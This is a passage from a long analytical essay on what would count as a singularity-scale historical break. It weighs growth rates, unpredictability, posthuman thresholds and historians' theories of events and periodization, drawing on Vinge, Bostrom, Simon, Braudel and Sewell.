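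We can also test Morris's story about the hunter against Muehlhauser's figures. Between 1900 and 2000, world income per head rose from 679 to 6,539 dollars while the population nearly quadrupled, so total output grew more than thirtyfold. A Londoner of 1900 would have found much of the year 2000 astonishing, but would still have recognised wages, newspapers, trains and elections. Thirtyfold growth destroyed the hunters' world because hunting could not supply it, but industrial society was able to supply it at least once.

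### Levels of transformation and rates of growth

People writing about AI often call a technology transformative if its effects would be comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complain that nobody has explained what "comparable" means, and that consultants also use "transformative" for changes in banking. They propose three levels of transformation, each corresponding to a different kind of past change.

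At the lowest level, a technology transforms one important part of life, as nuclear weapons transformed war and relations between great powers despite having few economic uses. At the middle level, a technology such as electricity spreads through most of the economy and makes many other inventions possible. At the highest level, the character of civilisation itself changes, which has happened twice, with farming and with industry. Electricity and the internal combustion engine altered daily life almost everywhere, but neither alone did as much as the move from foraging to settled life.

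All three levels require a change to be practically irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mean that no group could undo it, however determined and well supplied. Trying to abolish electricity today, for example, would probably kill a great many people. But this condition does little to separate large changes from small ones. They also mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has been in use since the 1870s and is very hard to replace, but nobody would call it a turning point in history.

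Economists define the highest level more exactly. They commonly call growth explosive if world output rises by 30 per cent a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. An economy growing at 30 per cent doubles in 2.6 years and is nearly fourteen times as large after ten. At 3.5 per cent, the recent average according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours interview, doubling takes twenty years.

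This threshold is useful because anyone can check whether an economy has crossed it, but it can mislead in both directions. An economy that loses half its output in a war and recovers it in two and a half years grows explosively during the recovery but only returns to its earlier size. Wiblin considers a world in which growth triples to 10.5 per cent a year. Growth there never comes near the threshold, yet after a century the economy is about 22,000 times as large as at the start. A growth rate is therefore a poor guide to the size of a change unless one also knows how long the growth lasts and whether output is rising above its old peak.

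### The frontier, the average and the total

These measures cover different groups of people. Morris scores the most advanced group at each date. Muehlhauser's figures for income and length of life are averages, and the threshold for explosive growth applies to the world total. A change that is very large on one measure can therefore barely show up on the others.

Imagine a world of 1,000 people in which one person, the frontier, produces 100 units a year and everyone else produces 10. The total is 10,090 and the average is just over 10. Here are four things that could happen to it:

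| Change | Frontier | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader becomes ten times as productive | 10 times | up 9% | up 9% |
| Everyone else catches up with the leader | No change | 9.9 times | 9.9 times |
| The population grows tenfold, with the same mix of incomes | No change | No change | 10 times |
| 750 of the 999 others die | No change | up 3% | down 74% |

Even the average can mislead. It rises by 9 per cent in the first row, although 999 out of 1,000 people have exactly what they had before. In the last row it rises because most of the people who had less have died.

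The third row resembles what happened after the invention of farming. Human numbers grew from a few million to about a billion by 1800, while income per head hardly moved. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in a comment reprinted by the economist Brad DeLong, argues that incomes stayed flat before industry because population grew, not because technology failed to progress, as Kremer's model also assumes. Someone who looked only at averages would conclude that very little happened for ten thousand years, even though energy use at Morris's frontier, the Western core, rose from about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in 10,000 BC to 38,000 in 1800.

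The frontier, in turn, can be a poor guide to how everyone else lives. Pomeranz notes that in 2008 the average American used 43 times as much energy as the average Bangladeshi. For comparison, Morris has energy use at the frontier rising 57-fold since the Ice Age. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Morris also counts food and raw materials.)

Reach is therefore a separate criterion from size, and it can be measured in more than one way. The obvious measure is the share of people who have the new thing, such as a steam engine or a longer life. A broader measure also includes people whom the change affects even though they have no part in it. During the Opium War of 1840 to 1842, British ships destroyed Chinese ones, so industry affected China as a military threat long before it made most Chinese people richer.

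It is better to count everyone whose life the change alters, whether or not they benefit. None of the yardsticks above sets a minimum, but if most people's work, families and prospects stayed much the same, it could hardly be said that human affairs cannot continue after the change. Even an extraordinary gain at the frontier mostly affects a few people, unless they gain enough power over everyone else to change most people's lives.

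### Whether a change spreads through the economy

Reach also includes the range of activities that change. A technology may improve very quickly and transform one kind of work while the rest goes on as before. In the blog post *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin wrote that the copy of Kurzweil's 2005 book he was waiting to review had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. At the time, anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

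Quiggin had set out the economics a week earlier in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). If computing power doubles every two years, it becomes about a thousand times cheaper in twenty. What this does to the economy depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which people increase their use of something when its price falls by 1 per cent. Call the elasticity e and suppose that it stays constant. Spending is price times quantity, so when the price falls to a thousandth,

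new spending ÷ old spending = 1000^(e − 1)

Suppose the price of computation falls a thousandfold. If e, the price elasticity of demand, is exactly 1, people buy a thousand times as much computation and spend the same amount as before. If e is 1.2, their spending rises to about four times what it was. If e is 0.8, spending falls to about a quarter, because people mostly use computers for the same things as before, now at almost no cost. So a modest difference in how people respond to the price determines whether computing takes up a growing share of the economy or shrinks to a negligible one.

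A sector's share of the economy matters because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. Quiggin estimated that technical progress in digital communications had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990. Suppose all digital sectors grow at 70 per cent and everything else at 3 per cent. If digital sectors make up 2 per cent of the economy, total growth is 4.3 per cent. If they make up 40 per cent, it is nearly 30 per cent, about the level economists call explosive.

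Quiggin called this a knife-edge because steady growth of around 3 per cent continues only if the elasticity is very close to 1. He suggested that it might be, because many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each further step in accuracy takes a multiple of the computation needed for the last. Even a collapse in the price of computation would then bring only gradual improvement. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a little above 1 and was not convinced that a singularity was near.

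Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to AI when he reposted the review on 29 November 2026. The price of AI computation is falling steeply, and he asked whether demand, which is growing fast, will grow fast enough. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, he expects most of the money now going into data centres to be lost. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but said nobody can tell for sure.

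This argument is hard to use as a forecast because the elasticity may not stay the same. It describes demand for what computation can do now, and demand could jump if machines became able to do work that people currently have to hire one another to do. Spending is also an imperfect measure of reach. In Quiggin's low-demand case, computing becomes almost free, and people could then use it in nearly everything they do while it made up almost none of the economy.

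## Whether the future must be unpredictable or no longer human

Speed, size and reach are matters of degree, but many writers think that a singularity-scale change would also have to differ from other changes in kind. Some say that people living before it could not foresee or understand what came after. Others say that those who came after would no longer be human. Authors often combine the two ideas because they expect superhuman minds to bring about both, but either could happen without the other. If astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to kill everyone on a known date, everybody could predict the end of humanity. Nobody in 1913 could have described the Europe of 1919, yet the people living there were still human.

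### Opera and flatworms

Vinge said in an interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, that he spoke of a singularity because things beyond that point are completely unknowable. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the arrival of superhuman creatures are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He added that long-term thinking is impractical for anyone who expects a singularity, and spent the talk on futures without one.

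Vinge used the flatworm to distinguish a singularity from earlier inventions, which also had consequences that nobody expected. Futurismic's *Singularity school with Vernor Vinge* (2009) quotes his example of the printing press. Before Gutenberg, a listener could have followed an explanation of the press and its consequences, even without believing it, but no explanation would work on a goldfish or a flatworm. Vinge also liked to imagine Mark Twain arriving in the twenty-first century by time machine, and thought Twain would catch up within a day or two.

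Vinge claims that the future after a singularity would be incomprehensible, which is a stronger claim than that it would be unforeseeable. People beforehand could not work out what it would be like, and they could not understand it even if a visitor from that future explained it to them.

### The forager and Thomas More

No Ice Age forager could have foreseen the cities, armies and tax collectors that farming would lead to, but a forager could have understood a description of them. Foragers know a great deal about plants, so they could grasp the idea of burying some of the seeds and guarding the place where they grow. They might be more puzzled about why anyone would want to work so hard. Rent, debt and taxes would take longer to explain, since a forager may never have met anyone who owned more than they could carry, but a patient visitor could explain even these using familiar things, such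 as owing a favour or obeying a strong man.

Thomas More is a good sixteenth-century test case because he had practice imagining other societies. In *Utopia* (1516), he invented a country with a six-hour working day, toleration of most religions, and chickens hatched by artificial heat. If someone had asked him to describe our time, he would still have failed to predict electricity, germs, aircraft, and a population of eight billion.

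The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2007) cites Robert Heilbroner's argument that almost everyone before the eighteenth century expected material life to stay as it was. The records of the earliest kingdoms contain many dreams of triumph and ruin, but no suggestion that ordinary people might one day live differently. This weakens foresight as a measure of how large a change is, because someone who expects no material change will fail to foresee a modest one as surely as an enormous one.

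If More came here, he would need longer than Twain to understand our world, perhaps a year. He might find the decline of the church's authority harder to take in than the telephone. But he was a lawyer and a member of parliament, so he would recognise contracts, courts and elections. The forager would need longer still, but would also come to understand our world, because foragers of the late Ice Age had much the same brains as we do. In a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded to an email list under the heading *Singularity*, Vinge likewise argued that the human mind's innate flexibility could accommodate past technology. He expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

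Vinge's flatworm comparison measures the distance between two kinds of mind. If the people who live after a change think no better than we do, we could in principle learn whatever they understand. Only a superhuman mind could make the future incomprehensible in that sense, so this version of unpredictability tests for the cause Vinge already had in mind. No war, plague or medical discovery could pass the test, however much it changed. The weaker version, that people could not have foreseen what happened, is too lenient, since farming, printing and the First World War all pass.

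### What an ant knows about people

Even if superhuman minds appear, the claim that the future would be completely unpredictable is hard to defend. Hanson (1998) collected comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Bostrom, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), separates three claims: that technology will advance extremely fast, that superintelligence will appear, and that nobody can predict what follows. He thought the first two could be true and the third false, and that building unpredictability into the definition of the singularity "tends to create a mental block".

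His main argument is that if knowledge of the world after a singularity is impossible, and not merely scarce, then nobody can anticipate how anything done today would affect that world. There would then be no reason to try to make the singularity go well. Yet almost everyone who writes about the singularity, Vinge included, thinks some ways of approaching it are better than others.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent agents competed, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict part of what they did. And if people built a superintelligence without a serious mistake, it would have its makers' values and the power to shape the world to fit them, so a forecaster could start from what those makers were likely to want. He called this the track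 hypothesis, because each plausible set of values would put history on a track to a particular end state. This forecast depends heavily on the makers avoiding a serious mistake. But Bostrom needs his forecasts only to be reasonable enough to argue about, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Hal Finney (1998), another participant, used Vinge's comparison with animals to argue against him. Finney wrote that we may be like ants beside superhuman minds, but ants successfully predict some of what humans do. Vinge himself made at least one prediction about how superhuman minds behave. He suggested that the singularity might explain why we have never met other intelligent life in space, because advanced civilisations become too strange to interact with.

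According to the writer Damien Broderick, in the same *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Sandberg complained that inquiry stops once somebody says that nothing can be predicted, much as it does when a believer says that something is the will of God.

It is more useful to treat predictability as a matter of degree. Bostrom points out that ruling out even one scenario is a kind of prediction, and that the far future can be easier to predict than the near one. For example, people may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey but still know where she will be after five hours. On this view, a break would sharply reduce how much people can foresee, but not to zero.

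### How near the horizon lies

Any future is unpredictable if it is distant enough. Nobody can describe life on Earth in a million years, but a long series of small changes would make it just as unpredictable as a break would. Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity – Clarifying Timing Claims* that the real difference between Vinge's view and the common one is timing. Most people accept that a billion years could bring changes beyond anything they can imagine. Vinge thought that superhuman machines could bring such changes within a few years, and that this would happen in the next few decades. Hanson complained that Vinge had not supported this with an analysis, which is a fair objection to the forecast. Even so, timing explains what makes the singularity special better than unpredictability alone does.

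Suppose that people can foresee the main features of life h years ahead. In ordinary times h hardly changes, so the horizon moves forward as they do and they never reach it. Now suppose that a singularity will happen at a date T. At any earlier date t, people can see

the smaller of h and T − t

years ahead. If h is fifty and T is 2100, people in 2030 can see as far as 2080 and notice nothing odd. After 2050 their view starts to shrink. In 2090 they can see ten years ahead, and in 2099 only one. The difference between an ordinary horizon and a singularity is that the singularity stays where it is while people approach it.

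The fifty years are only an illustration. No single number would suit every subject, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while nobody can reliably predict next year's exchange rates. How far ahead people can predict may also shrink for some and not for others. In the message that Hanson forwarded, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would be right to regard the singularity as a horizon. Kurzweil also expected that history would appear to rupture only to people without enhancements.

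For a singularity-scale break, a large part of what matters to people would have to become unforeseeable at short range. A close election doesn't meet that standard, because although its result is unpredictable the night before, most of life goes on in the same way whoever wins. The combined case meets it fairly well. Someone who learned that three quarters of humanity would die next month could not say which governments, currencies or cities would still function in a year, but could easily predict that the survivors would grow food, bring up children and mourn the dead.

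### A change of the subject

Vinge had another reason to prefer "singularity" to "horizon". A horizon, he wrote in the same message, implies that whoever crosses it stays the same. He compared the coming change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so great that the description seems wrong. For the same reason, he found it hard to think of the singularity as "us" moving along to better things.

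The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon has developed this idea furthest, in *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019). He distinguishes a change in the condition of a subject from a change of the subject, where the subject is whoever or whatever a history is about. In a history of England, the country gains a parliament and wins and loses an empire, but it remains England throughout. Enlightenment philosophers gave humanity as a whole this kind of history, in which the same humankind became freer or more rational over time. In a change of the subject, one subject disappears and is replaced by another that did not develop out of it. Simon calls this unprecedented change, and by posthuman he means a new subject that is no longer human or never was.

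The Neanderthals provide a rough example from prehistory. For them, the spread of modern humans was the end of the story and not a new stage in it. (Even so, the two groups interbred, so the replacement was not quite complete.)

Simon puts nuclear war, climate catastrophe and the technological singularity in one category, although the first two destroy things and the third creates something. All three would result from human activity. He sees in each a point of no return after which people lose control over their own condition, whether to radioactive ruin, a climate past its tipping points or self-improving machines. Each could, at the extreme, end humankind or alter it beyond recognition. They also differ from older visions of the future, such as the society utopian socialists worked towards, because nobody works towards extinction as the fulfilment of human history.

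However, the category contains only the extreme versions. Bostrom thinks that even an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to cause extinction. If people survived, humanity would still be the subject of history, though in a terrible condition. Whether a nuclear war counts as unprecedented change in Simon's sense therefore depends on how it ends.

Simon is also writing about expectations, specifically how Western societies have imagined the future since the Second World War. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether any of these things will happen. His work is therefore evidence of what people now regard as the greatest possible change, but not of whether they are right.

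He also finds unprecedented change in attitudes to the past. On his account, protesters who want universities to remove statues of the imperialist Cecil Rhodes feel that the people who put them up were never "us". That may describe the protests well, but it sets a much lower standard for unprecedented change, since a student who wants the statue gone could be the great-grandchild of someone who helped to pay for it. If a change in whom people identify with counts as a change of the subject, such changes happen far too often to mark a singularity-scale break, so only the literal replacement of humans will do here.

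Reviewers have disagreed about Simon's book. Riebeling (2021), in *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, called it groundbreaking and noted that it raises questions about politics, continuity and rupture. Hauber (2021), in *The Theoretical Past*, admired its philosophy but found that Simon engaged only narrowly with current historical writing. Hauber observed that Simon preferred to take an example from Harry Potter, although environmental historians would have suited his subject better. Hauber also thought the emphasis on rupture left out the mundane side of research, since not all historical knowledge begins with a shock.

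Simon's account of change has a related problem. He argues that historians domesticate whatever is new by showing how it grew out of something old, as Max Weber did when he traced capitalism to a Protestant work ethic. In *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, Simon (2017) applied this argument to the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which humans alter the whole planet. He argued that explaining it as the latest stage of a long process contradicts the idea that it is unprecedented. But historians who trace a long process may be right that there was one. If every such finding counts as domestication, no evidence could show that a supposed rupture was gradual.

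Simon is more cautious in later work. In *Historical Futures*, Simon and Tamm (2021) describe some futures as disconnective and suggest that the future "we" may not consist of the same matter as the past "we". They add that these futures still bear some relation to the past, and that older hopes of progress and emancipation persist alongside them.

Replacement does not make a future permanently unknowable either. The philosopher David Roden (2011) argues that posthumans may not be inaccessible to us in principle, and that we might be able to give an account of them, but only while they were emerging or afterwards. He concludes that anyone who wants to understand and evaluate posthuman life has an interest in creating posthumans or becoming one. That is a strange reason to take a step that may be irreversible, but his distinction between prediction and understanding is sound, since people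 could fail to foresee their successors and still understand them quite well after meeting them.

### When "me" and "you" stop mattering

The historian Yuval Noah Harari defines a singularity as the moment when the concepts that give our world meaning become irrelevant. In a passage from *Sapiens* quoted in a profile reposted by CFHU, the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, he says this moment is coming and gives "me, you, men, women, love and hate" as examples of such concepts. Ubiquity's *an evolutionary singularity* explains that anything that happened after that would be meaningless to us. Harari also thinks people may soon be able to engineer their own desires, so he ends the book by asking, "What do we want to want?" People who can choose their desires can no longer answer that question by consulting the desires they already have.

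Concepts often lose their relevance. Thomas More was executed because he would not accept the king as head of the English church, a question that matters to few people in England today. But More, the forager and Mark Twain all loved and hated, and all knew the difference between themselves and other people. Harari's examples are shared concepts like these. His definition is most useful if read as the loss of concepts that every known human society has had. "Me" and "you" might lose their relevance, for instance, if minds could merge or copy themselves.

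On that reading, the standard is very demanding, and neither farming nor industry comes close to meeting it. It is also unclear for whom the concepts must become irrelevant. If only a small group gave up love and hatred, those concepts would still be relevant to almost everyone.

### Bostrom's thresholds

Bostrom takes a different approach and tries to say in numbers what a posthuman condition would be. It must have at least one of these features:

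- a population of more than a trillion
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large share of people whose mental abilities exceed those of today's cleverest human by more than two standard deviations
- most people able to decide almost entirely, and nearly always, what they see, hear and feel
- human psychological suffering as a rare occurrence
- any change as large or as profound as one of these

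Bostrom concedes that his list is vague and arbitrary. Unlike Simon's definition, it does not require anyone to stop being human. A trillion people with ordinary bodies and jobs would qualify, and so would a population whose only change was that it had stopped ageing. If the yearly risk of death stays constant, life expectancy is roughly 1 divided by that risk, so a life expectancy of 500 years corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent. He says that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, so a population could face about twice that death rate throughout life and still reach the 500-year threshold.

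The population threshold of a trillion is less extreme than it sounds. It is about 150 times the 6.6 billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. By his figures, about 5 million people were alive ten thousand years ago. A threshold set in the same proportion then would have been about 760 million, which humanity passed before 1835. Judged by population alone, we would already count as posthuman by a forager's standard. The other items have no such precedent. Life expectancy, for example, has only about tripled since the Ice Age and would have to rise roughly sevenfold to meet its threshold.

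Most of the items also require a change to affect many people, because they describe averages or large parts of the population. Suppose some people can expect to live 1,000 years and everyone else 73. If the long-lived are 1 per cent of the population, average life expectancy is 82. It passes 500 only when they make up more than 46 per cent.

Bostrom's definition of the posthuman condition doesn't depend on how quickly humanity reaches it. He describes one path on which humanity gets there gradually and another on which it gets there abruptly, and he reserves the term "singularity hypothesis" for the abrupt one. A condition that took ten thousand years to arrive could therefore be posthuman by his definition without anyone having lived through a break.

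### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the strict version of each test to six cases. A case passes Vinge's test if people living before it could not have understood the result even with an explanation. It passes Simon's test if humans literally disappear or lose their place as the subject of history.

| Case | Beyond our understanding | Humans replaced or gone | Shared concepts lose relevance | On Bostrom's list |
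|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming replaces foraging | No | No | No | No |
| A trillion people live much as we do | No | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone lives for centuries, with minds like ours | No | Disputable | No | Yes |
| An asteroid kills everyone on a known date | No | Yes | Yes, since nobody is left to use them | Only through the last item |
| Superhuman machines run the world and people live on | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if machines count as population |
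| The combined case | No | No | No | Only through the last item |

The asteroid is the clearest case against requiring unpredictability. It would meet Ulam's only condition, that human affairs could not continue, yet the outcome would be easy to foresee. Simon's test handles the asteroid correctly but misses every change in which people remain human. A world without psychological suffering might differ more from ours than ours does from the forager's, yet its history would still be about humans. Bostrom's list includes that world, but it also includes one like ours with far more people.

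The arrival of successors that humans could not understand, or the replacement of humanity, would probably be enough for a break on the scale of a singularity if it happened within a lifetime and affected most people. It is much harder to show that such a break requires either one. The best argument for requiring incomprehensible successors assumes that only superhuman minds can change history that much. Requiring replacement would exclude changes that many people would consider larger than some replacements.

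The combined case fails every strict test of kind and qualifies for Bostrom's list only as a change comparable to the others. If "comparable" means that the population changes by a similar factor, up or down, it would have to fall from today's 8.3 billion to about 70 million, so more than 99 per cent of people would have to die. If it means similarly profound, the list includes no way to weigh billions of deaths against the end of suffering or a life of 500 years.

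## What historians require before they call something a break

Historians have to decide what counts as a break whenever they divide the past into periods, since each dividing line implies that people lived differently before and after it. They have learned to be wary of these lines, because some battles that terrified people across a continent changed very little, while farming changed how people lived but spread too slowly for anyone at the time to report its arrival.

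### Braudel's layers of time

Fernand Braudel (1902–1985), a French historian of the Mediterranean, did much to make his colleagues doubt the importance of sudden events. His *Histoire et sciences sociales* (1958) divided historical time into layers that move at different speeds. The fastest is the short time of individuals and newspapers, which contains events such as battles, crimes, floods and railway accidents. The next layer consists of conjunctures, or swings that take decades, as when European prices rose from 1791 to 1817 and then fell until 1852. The deepest consists of structures, which change so slowly that they outlast many generations. Braudel called this timescale the *longue durée*, or long duration. Mountain herders, for example, move their flocks along the same routes for centuries because climate and pasture limit where they can go. Ways of thinking can be just as confining.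 Scholars hardly questioned Aristotle's picture of the universe until Galileo, Descartes and Newton replaced it.

Braudel compared an event to an explosion whose smoke fills the minds of people at the time but whose flame soon goes out. In the preface to his book on the Mediterranean, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Out of Italy*, he told readers to "distrust this history with its still burning passions". The anthropologist Alan Macfarlane's 1996 talk *Fernand Braudel and Global History* gives the Battle of Lepanto as an example of such an event. Christian fleets destroyed most of the Ottoman navy there in 1571, and much of Europe rejoiced, but the Ottomans had a new fleet within a year. Macfarlane's example of a conjuncture is the Industrial Revolution.

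Braudel had personal reasons for disliking events. He wrote much of the Mediterranean book in a German prison camp while the radio reported one disaster after another, and he later said that he had to reject these events and believe that destiny was written at a deeper level. This may explain why he said so little about how the layers affect one another, though it does not make him wrong. Macfarlane compares his books to museums in which only a narrow staircase joins the floors. Braudel doubted that little causes could ever produce something of long duration, which rules out by assumption that an event could bring down a structure.

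Structures do end, as Braudel's example of Aristotle shows. In *Lessons of the Longue Durée*, Lee (2018) stresses that Braudel's long duration has a beginning and an end, unlike the even slower time of what is true of human beings in every age. Braudel's layers therefore suggest a demanding test, that a break must alter things that had lasted for centuries. A singularity-scale break would have to do this within a lifetime. Braudel's evidence makes such a change look rare, but he does not argue that it is impossible.

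### Sewell's definition of an event

The American historian William Sewell agrees with Braudel that most of social life reproduces itself with little change from year to year, but he thinks that when change comes, it usually comes in bursts. In *Logics of History* (2005), he defines a historical event as a branching chain of occurrences that contemporaries recognise as notable and that lastingly transforms structures. He first set out the idea in the article *Historical events as transformations of structures* (1996).

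Sewell defines a structure more specifically than Braudel does, as a set of schemas and resources that sustain each other. Schemas are the rules, habits and assumptions that people carry from one situation to another, such as how to vote, how to address a priest, or the idea that husbands rank above wives. Resources are whatever gives people power, including land, weapons, skill, knowledge and loyalty. The power a resource gives depends on people's schemas. Blankets keep people warm, but among the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of Canada, a chief could also gain prestige, allies and labour by giving them away at a ceremony called a potlatch. People also learn schemas from resources. A factory worker, for example, learns the rules of wage labour by passing through the gate and clocking in each morning.

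The two parts reinforce each other, so most disturbances do not last. Sewell's example is a fight in a bar. Usually the bouncer throws somebody out and the evening continues. But if one of the men is black and the other white, the fight may grow into a brawl, the police may respond with violence, and the city may riot. The mayor may be discredited and investors may leave. The breach has then spread from the rules of drinking to race relations, policing and the economy, and has become very hard to repair. Sewell requires a *branching* chain because a single breach, however shocking, seldom transforms anything, since people have ways of dealing with it.

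### Twelve days in July 1789

Sewell tests his definition on the taking of the Bastille, the royal fortress and prison in Paris. By the summer of 1789 the French state was nearly bankrupt and bread was scarce. The monarchy and the National Assembly, which delegates of the commoners had proclaimed in June, both claimed authority over the country. On 11 July Louis XVI dismissed Jacques Necker, a popular minister, and began to surround Paris with troops.

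Crowds filled the streets on the 12th. On the morning of the 14th they seized between thirty and forty thousand muskets from the Invalides, a military building, but found no ammunition, so they crossed the city to the Bastille, which held gunpowder. Nearly a hundred attackers died in the assault. Inside they found seven prisoners, four of them forgers and three mad. The crowd killed the commander and carried his head around the city on a pike.

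The Assembly, meeting at Versailles, first saw this as disastrous news because its members thought a riot would give the king an excuse to crush them. But the king found he could not trust his soldiers. He withdrew them, recalled Necker, and on 17 July came to Paris and put the rebels' rosette on his hat. The Assembly's speeches changed with the situation. On the 16th one deputy praised the courage of the Parisians. On the 20th others distinguished ordinary riots from legitimate revolutions. On the 23rd, after a crowd had murdered two more officials, even a conservative who wanted the killing to stop called the attack of 14 July a national insurrection against despotism.

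Before July 1789, "revolution" meant any great change in the affairs of a state, and people could have used it for the king's attempted coup. Afterwards it meant that the people had risen and rightfully replaced their government. Sewell counts this new idea as the lasting transformation and dates the event from 12 to 23 July. Resources changed along with the schema, because the muskets now belonged to a city militia that the king did not control. Without that shift in power, he argues, the joy in the streets would not have produced a new concept of revolution.

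The second part of Sewell's definition, recognition by contemporaries, conflicts with Braudel's advice to distrust what contemporaries felt. The fall of the Bastille supports Sewell. One specialist on the attack thinks that the capture of the Invalides mattered more militarily, yet few people remember it, because it was bloodless and the building had no reputation for tyranny. Parisians' beliefs about the Bastille were partly false, but they helped to cause what followed. False beliefs had a similar effect a few weeks later, when villagers in much of France armed themselves against imaginary brigands. The Assembly mistook the panic for a general peasant revolt and abolished feudal privileges on the night of 4 August. A historian who dismissed these beliefs could not explain why the law changed.

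Still, a large change need not be notable at the time. Mathieu (2020), in *Is Historical Temporality "Heterogeneous" and "Contingent"?*, reports two counterexamples from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's review of Sewell's book. The car industry settled in Detroit and the film industry in Hollywood through chains of occurrences with lasting effects, but hardly anyone at the time saw these moves as historic. Farming is a stronger counterexample because it transformed nearly every existing structure. For a singularity-scale break, however, requiring that people notice the change at the time makes little practical difference, because they could hardly miss a change that overturned most of their lives within a single lifetime.

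Sewell's definition also sets no minimum size. In another chapter, *A Theory of the Event* (2005), he accepts that the difference between reproducing a structure and transforming it is one of degree. A divorce may transform a family while leaving the institution of marriage unchanged. Events also have no natural boundaries. The fall of the Bastille contains smaller events and belongs to larger ones, and a historian of city militias might choose different dates from Sewell's. So a claim that something was a break is incomplete unless it specifies which structures broke. The storming of the Bastille gave France a new source of political authority, but left farming methods, family life and lifespans much as they were.

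### Contingent and important

Many large changes follow from causes that had been building up for a long time. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, the political scientists Laura García-Montoya and James Mahoney try to distinguish these from changes that depended on a single event. They define a critical event as one that is both contingent and causally important for a particular outcome.

An event is contingent if the best available expectations, whether from a theory or from common sense, pointed the other way. García-Montoya and Mahoney propose to measure this by imagining the possible ways in which things could have gone and asking in what share of them the event does not occur. Causal importance has two sides:

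- Necessity: how far the outcome depended on the event, so that it would probably have failed to happen otherwise.
- Sufficiency: how far the event was enough to bring the outcome about, even if other circumstances had been different.

To count as critical, an event must score well above 50 per cent on at least one of these two measures and well above zero on both. The second requirement excludes trivial conditions such as oxygen in Paris, which was necessary for the French Revolution but did almost nothing to produce it.

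Sewell's account contains a good candidate. After killing the commander of the Bastille, the crowd called for the deaths of the other soldiers who had defended it. Some of the troops who had joined the attack then asked for mercy for the prisoners, and the crowd agreed at once. Sewell thinks that if the crowd had massacred them, the Assembly might never have embraced the attack, and the modern idea of revolution might not have appeared. The change of mood was hard to predict and may have mattered a great deal. But nobody can count possible worlds, so a figure such as 60 per cent would only express how confident a historian felt. The method is useful mainly because it makes historians state what they think would have happened otherwise.

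García-Montoya and Mahoney do not claim that a critical event explains most outcomes. Some important causes are entirely expected, and sometimes many small, ordinary causes gradually add up to a surprising result. The two scholars treat this gradual explanation as a rival that historians should test against the critical event in each case.

The requirement of contingency fits a technological singularity poorly. If Kurzweil or anyone else could correctly derive its date from a long-established growth curve, its arrival would be expected, and it could not be a critical event however much it changed. Contingency helps explain why history took one path rather than another, but it doesn't show how large the change is, as with the predicted asteroid.

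### How historians divide world history

Historians divide the past into periods and give reasons for where each begins and ends, a practice called periodization. Events as brief as the fall of the Bastille rarely serve as boundaries in world history. William Green argued in *Periodizing world history* (1995) that the reasons for choosing boundaries have to come from a theory of change. To write a single history of the world rather than a collection of regional ones, historians must explain what has linked the fates of its peoples. Green found no theory that did this satisfactorily. For the time being, he recommended four epochs, divided at roughly 1000 BC, AD 400 to 600, and 1492.

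Green's last epoch runs from Columbus to the present and includes all of industrialization. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry was the greatest break since farming, but Green also had practical reasons for his choice. Teachers need periods of manageable size, and much more evidence survives for some centuries than for others. Whether a textbook starts a new chapter at some date is therefore only weak evidence about whether a break happened then.

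Jerry Bentley's *Cross-Cultural Interactions and Periodization in World History* proposes a more definite criterion, a change in contact between societies, above all through mass migration, empire-building and long-distance trade. Bentley used such changes to distinguish six periods. He conceded that no such scheme can cover the whole world at all times, and that the history of a single society may need its own divisions.

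Hawaii shows why he had to make that concession. Captain James Cook landed there in 1779 and died in a fight on the beach. Scholars dispute whether the Hawaiians had taken him for a god. Sewell retells the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's account of what followed. The chief Kamehameha honoured Cook's memory, protected European traders, and used their guns and ships to conquer all the islands. In 1819 his widow publicly broke the tabus, the sacred rules separating men from women and chiefs from commoners, and the system collapsed. Within forty years, contact with outsiders had overturned the islands' politics and religion. This was a break for Hawaiians by almost any standard, but most people elsewhere never heard of it.

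Peter Stearns applies stricter tests in *Rethinking the Long 19th Century in World History*. The "long nineteenth century" is Eric Hobsbawm's name for the period from the mid-eighteenth century to the First World War. This period works well for western Europe, and Stearns tests whether it also works for the world by asking how many regions the dates fit, whether life in the period contrasts clearly with life before it, and whether it has new themes of its own.

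The dates fit western Europe and India, where British power grew as the Mughal empire declined, but not Japan or Russia, whose great reforms came after 1850. China is arguably another exception, because it kept a trading advantage over the West until the 1830s or 1840s. The contrast with the preceding centuries is also weak, since American crops such as the potato were still raising populations in Europe and Asia, and the Ottoman and Russian empires continued much as before.

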